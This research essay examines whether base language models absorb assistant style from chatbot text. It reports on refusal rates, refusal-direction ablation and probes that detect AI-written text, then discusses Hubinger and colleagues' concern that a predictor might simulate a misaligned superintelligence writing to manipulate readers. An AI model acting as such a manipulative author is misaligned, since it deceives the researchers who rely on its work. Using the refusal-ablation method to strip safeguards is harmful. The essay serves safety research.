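The most direct test of assistant behaviour in base models concerns refusals. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and generated each reply by always choosing the most likely next token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing everything.

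One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text in the training data isn't necessary for this behaviour. But its refusals were short and blunt, while the two newer base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, often refused the way a chat model does.

Kissane and colleagues also looked for the source of the refusals in the models' activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and a direction taken from the chat version had similar effects. Removing it from the LLaMA 1 base model did not stop the refusals. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in the newer models, but it may create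 a partly new one in LLaMA 1.

ChatGPT transcripts in the newer models' data could explain this difference, but three models are too few to show it. LLaMA 1 was also less capable and sometimes only repeated the instruction. Google had removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, which might make the model more likely to continue a prompt with a refusal, and Qwen 1.5 may have had instruction data like Qwen2's. The Qwen base model could follow its chat version's template without tuning, while the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the template.

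All three base models received prompts that named a user and an assistant, with the assistant speaking next. In a follow-up test described in the comments, such cues had a large effect. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a collection of text from 2020, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers, and 100% when it also described a chat with a helpful and polite "artificial intelligence assistant". Many of these refusals were statements that it did not understand or could not carry out the request. This was an informal check of one model, but ChatGPT's output can't have caused the change, because Pythia's data was collected before ChatGPT existed.

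### Names and favourite words

Besides refusing requests, a base model can resemble an assistant by calling itself ChatGPT, but this report does not establish how often newer base models do so. Kissane and colleagues counted "As an AI" as one of several signs of refusal but gave no separate figure for it, and a base model could use the phrase without naming any company. The rate would also depend on the prompt, because a model is more likely to name itself when continuing a transcript that introduces an AI assistant than when continuing a news story.

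There is a little more evidence on the words assistants favour, and it suggests that base models have not drifted strongly towards using them. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, the base Llama 3.2 rarely used words such as "nuanced". But it was continuing abstracts from 2020, so the openings it was given contained no assistant prose to imitate. I found no controlled comparison of these words in base models from before and after 2022.

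High rates of such features in a base model would not prove contamination by chatbot text either. Freeburg traces the em dash habit to Markdown, which comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, and a rival proposal traces it to nineteenth-century books. Both sources are older than ChatGPT. To attribute a habit to chatbot text, researchers would have to compare models whose training data differs mainly in how much of that text it contains.

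### The author that the context suggests

Recent base models continue human openings in a human style, even though contamination would be expected to push them towards the assistant style. In tests by Milička and colleagues, base Llama 3.1 stayed closer to human style than the uncontaminated davinci-002. GPTZero and Pangram also rated continuations by the base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 as mostly human. Llama 3.1 is much larger than davinci-002, so the comparison doesn't show that contamination is harmless, but the results are evidence against a general drift towards the assistant style.

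These results are compatible if a base model continues a text as its likely author would. Its training data contains text by many kinds of author, and the opening shows which of them is the most probable. In a simplified case with only two kinds, people and assistants, Bayes' rule gives

odds of an assistant after the opening = odds before × *P*(opening | assistant)/*P*(opening | person)

Assistant text in a base model's training data raises the starting odds that the model assigns to an assistant author, and the opening of a document can then raise or lower those odds. Suppose each human-written sentence is twice as likely to come from a person as from an assistant, and a chat layout is 100 times as likely to come before an assistant's text as before a person's. The table shows the resulting probability of an assistant author for models whose training data is 2% and 24% assistant text.

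| Opening | 2% assistant text | 24% assistant text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 24% |
| One human sentence | 1% | 14% |
| Ten human sentences | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Chat layout | 67% | 97% |

Both models would almost always continue ten human-written sentences in a human style, and would usually continue a chat layout as an assistant, even though one has seen very little assistant text. Pythia's refusals and Llama's human-sounding continuations fit this pattern. The two models differ most when the opening is short or missing, so any drift toward assistant style should be easiest to find there. It should also be easier to find after the title of a small company's web page than after that of a government report, because assistant text is more common on .com pages than on .gov ones.

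Real models won't follow this rule exactly, because the calculation treats every sentence as independent evidence and ignores the text that the model adds. If a continuation begins with an assistant-like phrase, that phrase becomes part of the context and makes more such phrases likely. A small initial difference between two models could therefore grow over a long text.

Thomas and colleagues have already trained models that could test this explanation. For each collection, they pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's data, then measured how well it predicted text from other years. The models did best on years close to their own, and predicted earlier text better than later text. The researchers measured only prediction error, which reflects changes in subject matter as well as style. They could test the explanation by giving the 2021 and 2024 models the same openings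 and counting favoured words, refusals and self-descriptions in the continuations. If the explanation is right, the gap between the two models should be largest when the opening is only a title, and shrink as the human-written opening gets longer. If the gap stayed the same after several hundred words of human writing, that would mean contamination had changed the model's writing in general, whichever author the context suggested.

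## Is assistant style the "AI author" a predictor learns to recognise?

If a base model continues each text as its likely author would, it will sometimes write what an AI would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes this as a major danger of relying on a pure predictor, a language model that only predicts text and has no assistant role. In its main example, someone who wants help with AI safety research gives the predictor the title and opening lines of an outstanding paper and lets it write the rest. If the paper is better than anything people are likely to write, its most probable author may be an AI, and the predictor will write what it expects from that AI.

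The AI it predicts could be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and could have written the paper to manipulate readers. The predictor doesn't need to have seen text by such an AI, or to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a person of ordinary ability who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust.

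Chess illustrates the shift from human to AI authors. An exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. As AI improves, the same shift should happen in other kinds of work. The growing amount of AI text on the web also makes an AI author more likely, even before considering anything about the text itself.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this puts a limit on what anyone can safely request. Let *b* be the probability, according to the predictor, that a misaligned superintelligence already exists, and let *h* be the probability that people alone would produce the text in the prompt. The researchers assume that such an AI could make any observation appear, so the prompt's probability given that AI is about 1. The probability that the AI is behind the text is then

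*b*/(*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

With *b* = 0.1% and *h* = 1%, the result is 9%. For a more ambitious request, with *h* = 0.01%, it is 91%. The assumption is pessimistic because the AI would have to know what people will ask and choose to fake it. If it did so only one time in a hundred, the 91% would fall to about 9%.

How much a prompt can reduce this risk depends on which features of the text make the predictor infer an AI author, meaning only that its next-word probabilities shift towards what an AI would write. If only the assistant style causes this shift, a prompt in plain human prose should make the model predict what a very gifted person would write, however advanced the content. If the content also contributes, changing the style can't remove the risk. Most of the assistants in today's training data are ordinary chatbots, so the assistant style isn't dangerous in itself.

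### The article by "an AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues give one example of a model apparently recognising an AI author. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that called the future "both exciting and uncertain". When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the title instead, it continued with "Sophia".

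The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised its own article as typical AI prose, or that closing lines of this kind mostly appear in AI-written articles. The second answer is also ambiguous, because Sophia is the name of a well-known humanoid robot. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The researchers also got different outputs when they repeated the test later. The example shows what such an inference might look like, but it is very weak evidence about base models.

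### A worked example with a style cue

A calculation shows what a predictor could learn from style alone. Assume that AI wrote 10% of all documents, and that 95% of the AI documents came from assistants and 5% from AIs that write like a base model. Assume also that a single style cue appears in 98.5% of assistant texts, 9.2% of base-like texts and 1% of human texts. The first two rates are those at which Pangram flagged Anand and colleagues' matched continuations, while the 1% and the shares of documents are invented round figures. The example assumes that the predictor uses the cue correctly and has no other evidence.

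| Author | Before the cue | Cue fires | Cue does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 9.5% | 90.8% | 0.16% |
| Base-like AI | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.51% |
| Human | 90% | 8.7% | 99.3% |

The probability of an AI author rises from 10% to 91% when the cue is present and falls to 0.7% when it is absent. Almost all of the fall comes from assistants. The probability of a base-like AI stays at about 0.5%, which is about three quarters of the remaining probability of an AI author. An AI that does not write like an assistant therefore looks human from its style.

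These figures depend on the assumptions. If the cue fired on 2% of human texts, the probability of an AI author when it fires would fall from 91% to 84%. If base-like AIs wrote half of all AI documents, the probability of an AI author when the cue doesn't fire would rise from 0.7% to 4.9%. The absence of assistant style would then be a less reliable sign of human authorship, even if the detector recognised that style as accurately as before.

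### Continuations of AI-written openings

Xu and colleagues tested whether an AI-written opening affects how a base model continues it. Besides the human openings, they gave the same base and tuned models the first sentences of 256 AI-written passages from the same types of text.

GPTZero and Pangram rated the base Llama's continuations of human openings as almost entirely human. The base models' continuations of AI openings still looked far more human than the tuned models'. Xu and colleagues report that continuations looked only slightly more human after human openings than after AI openings, so one AI-written sentence was not enough to make a base model write like an assistant.

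A base model may still take account of who wrote the opening, because one sentence is little evidence. Suppose an assistant is twice as likely as a person to write each assistant-written sentence. If 2% of the model's training data is assistant text, one such sentence raises the probability of an assistant author to about 4%, while one equally informative human sentence lowers it to 1%. Even a model that inferred the author perfectly from this evidence and continued accordingly would produce only slightly fewer human-looking continuations after AI openings, consistent with the result. After ten assistant-written sentences, the probability of an assistant author would be 95%.

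Some of the AI openings may also have come from base models, since some were taken from RAID, which includes base-model text. An opening written by a base model gives little reason to expect an assistant. Both detectors also respond mainly to assistant style, so if a model inferred an AI author that writes like a person, they would still classify its continuation as human.

A better test would vary the length of the opening from one sentence to several pages and keep assistant and base-model openings separate. Researchers could then measure the probability a base model gives to a closing statement that an AI wrote the text, which Hubinger and colleagues list among their open questions. This could reveal that the model had inferred an AI author even if its continuation looked human.

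### The case for assistant manner alone

The simplest answer is that a predictor learns to recognise only the assistant manner. Pretraining rewards a model for telling two authors apart only if this helps it predict their text. Suppose that knowing the author reduces the loss by 0.2 nats per token on an assistant's text, but by only 0.01 on a base-like AI's text, which is already close to human text. With the shares from the worked example, the average reduction across all documents would be 0.019 nats per token for recognising assistants and 0.00005 for recognising base-like AIs. Training would therefore put much more pressure on the model to learn the assistant manner, since the reduction is 380 times as large.

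In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and compared the probabilities they gave to the two answers. The texts were students' chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles, and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. He also trained probes (simple classifiers that use a model's activations) and classifiers that used only word and word-pair frequencies.

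The table converts his results to AUROC. A score below 0.5 means a model tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The probe figures are medians that include tuned versions of the models.

| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes | Base models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Newspaper segments | at least 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.40–0.66 |
| Textbook summaries | at least 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.47–0.88 |

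All six base models scored below chance on the chat messages. Laubrock's analysis of the answers from Qwen 3 8B, which did worst, suggests that it failed because it treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs than the students' messages did. We would expect a model that equates AI with assistant style to make this mistake, missing AI that writes casual messages and suspecting students who use long nouns.

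Tuned models had similar trouble. In a pilot study, Laubrock showed the chat messages to four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI versions. Under every prompt, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude at most 14%. Human participants in a separate experiment told the messages apart fairly well (AUROC 0.82), so the texts contained usable clues.

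But this is limited evidence about prediction. Base models are bad at answering questions, and several of those Laubrock tested changed their answers depending on which option came first. The base OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. A model might use a clue when continuing a text even if it can't use it to answer a question. Giving the base Gemma 3 4B 16 labelled examples also raised its AUROC on the chat messages from 0.44 to 0.63, so what it classed as AI-written was not fixed.

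### The case for deeper traces

Laubrock's probes show that the models' activations contained much more information about authorship than their answers did. But word frequencies alone identified authorship at least as well, and so did a probe that read the representations of the words before the network had processed them. The information in the activations was therefore not necessarily a hidden trace of machine generation.

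The same signs also did not work for every type of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes tended to rank the messages the wrong way round. In another experiment, he fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The added judgments improved its answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but made it rate human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

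Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found more agreement between kinds of text. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B's activations using 16 collections of text that covered different subjects, languages, text generators and writing tasks. On related collections that they had not been trained on, the probes had an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.99. They came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 training examples.

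Quaremba and colleagues' results for social media posts in English, German, Russian and Chinese are the best evidence that probes detect more than vocabulary. Probes tested on one language after training on the other three averaged between 0.87 and 0.93, which a list of favourite English words could not achieve. The activations for machine text were also more alike and varied in fewer ways than those for human text. The researchers suggest that the model's activations contain a shared direction for machine text, but caution that they have not shown it to be universal.

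This direction may still represent assistant style. An assistant can be polished, general and evenly structured in Russian as well as in English. The researchers used RAID texts from four generators, three of them assistant-tuned, and their results for the fourth, Mistral, do not separate base from chat versions. They also found that the more an AI had edited a human text, the more machine-like its probe scores were. Assistants usually do this editing, so probes that measured assistant style would give the same result.

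*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond predictability. It reports that classifiers using a model's activations separated its own news summaries from human ones better than perplexity did. For the tuned Ministral 3 8B, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own. The activations must therefore contain a sign of authorship other than predictability. But this model was assistant-tuned, so that sign could again be its assistant style.

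A probe trained to distinguish human from base-model text would be a more decisive test, especially if it also recognised text from unfamiliar base models and from assistants. Researchers would still need to show that the model uses this information when it predicts text, because a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output.

The strongest theoretical argument for deeper traces is that evidence accumulates with length. If base-like AI text differs from human text by only 0.01 nats per token, 100 tokens provide 1 nat of evidence on average, enough to multiply the odds of a base-like AI author by about 2.7. After 1,000 tokens, the average is 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and would raise a starting probability of 0.5% to over 99%. A predictor could therefore treat a base-like AI as human in a short opening and still recognise it in a long document.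 To do this, the predictor would have to learn the small differences and keep track of them, and no experiment described here shows that base models do so.

### The case for content, date and capability

A predictor could also infer an AI author from evidence other than style. A web page from 2019 is unlikely to contain chatbot text, but one from 2026 may well. The chess example depends on both date and ability. If no person could have played a game at the time, we can conclude without studying its style that a computer played it.

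Direct evidence shows that base models use context in this way, though not very well. In some prompts, Laubrock stated what share of the texts in the study were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16, whatever the text looks like. The base models did shift towards "AI", by nearly the same amount for every text, but they multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 4. After tuning, five of the six models shifted too far, multiplying the odds by about 39 to 56,000.

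Those base models gave the stated share too little weight, so the Bayesian calculations here describe an ideal predictor rather than a real one. Context can also have a much larger effect when the model writes instead of answering a question. Pythia 12B refused far more requests when the prompt described an AI assistant, even though its training data predates ChatGPT and probably contained no modern assistant prose.

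Hubinger and colleagues found less consistent use of dates when they asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles with dates after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious conflicts between date and content, accepting a report of snow in New York in July and one about midterm elections in a year without any. Text-davinci-002 is an old, tuned model, so newer base models may do better.

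Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends most on evidence about capability, which is also the scarcest. None of these experiments gave a base model the beginning of a superhuman proof or research paper and measured whether it predicted an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues propose a simpler version that compares expert and amateur demonstrations of a task. If a model infers authorship from capability, it should attribute expert work to AI more often in tasks where AI outperforms people, and less often where people are still better.

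Such a test would need to separate the ideas in a text from its prose. The instructions in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) call for separate judgments about who originated a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. With a base model, researchers could rewrite the same superhuman result in the style of an assistant, a professor and a student. If the inferred author changed with the style but not with the difficulty of the result, that would support the view that predictors learn only the assistant style.

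An ideal predictor would combine style, small statistical traces, content and date, weighting each by how well it distinguishes the possible authors. In current web text, style is probably the easiest to learn, because assistants write most AI text and their style differs clearly from people's. That is no reason to expect a predictor to ignore the other evidence when it is strong.

### What a careful prompt can change

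Hubinger and colleagues use the term "careful conditioning" for choosing a predictor's input so that it predicts people rather than dangerous AIs. A prompt in plain human style is an obvious first step. In the worked example, such a prompt lowers the probability of an AI author from 10% to 0.7%, so a continuation in assistant style should be much less likely.

Human style is only weak evidence against an AI that imitates people. Suppose a prompt in human style also describes a result that is 1,000 times as likely to come from an AI as from a person, and that this ratio is the same for assistants and base-like AIs. The probability of an AI author then rises from 0.7% to 87%. Base-like AIs still account for about three quarters of that probability, so the style has mainly changed which kind of AI the predictor expects. A ratio of about 150 would make an AI author as likely as a human one.

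The safest remedy is to use less ambitious prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a series of increasingly improbable prompts, measuring the quality of the output from each, and stopping when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more likely without producing better work. They also think this approach cannot safely produce work beyond what any group of people could achieve, because a human author would no longer be plausible.

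Other prompts could make AI authors less likely through their content. For example, a prompt could describe a disaster that has destroyed the world's computer chip factories. This reduces the chance that someone will build a powerful AI later, but not the chance that one already exists. A prompt set in the past also reduces the chance that one already exists. But a model that knows what really happened may treat an invented past as fiction, or as a sign that something has manipulated the evidence.

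Developers could also remove AI text from the training data, hoping the predictor learns never to expect it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predictor is much less likely to learn this if any AI text gets through. A filter based on the style cue in the worked example would remove nearly all assistant text but keep 91% of base-like text. The remaining data would still be about 0.7% AI-written, and most of that would read like human prose. The predictor might then learn that AI authors write like people, which would make a human-style prompt even less useful. Even a perfect filter might fail, because a misaligned AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

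Repeated sampling increases the risk. If each output independently has a 0.7% chance of imitating an AI author, the chance that at least one of 100 outputs does so is about half. Most of those AI authors need not be misaligned, and the risk grows more slowly if the outputs share the same underlying uncertainty. Using each output as the prompt for the next adds to the problem, because the predictor's own text becomes evidence about the author. Hubinger and colleagues expect that models will be better at recognising generated text than at producing text indistinguishable from human writing. If they are right, the predictor could assign more probability to an AI author as a long document continues, even if the document began in a convincing human style.
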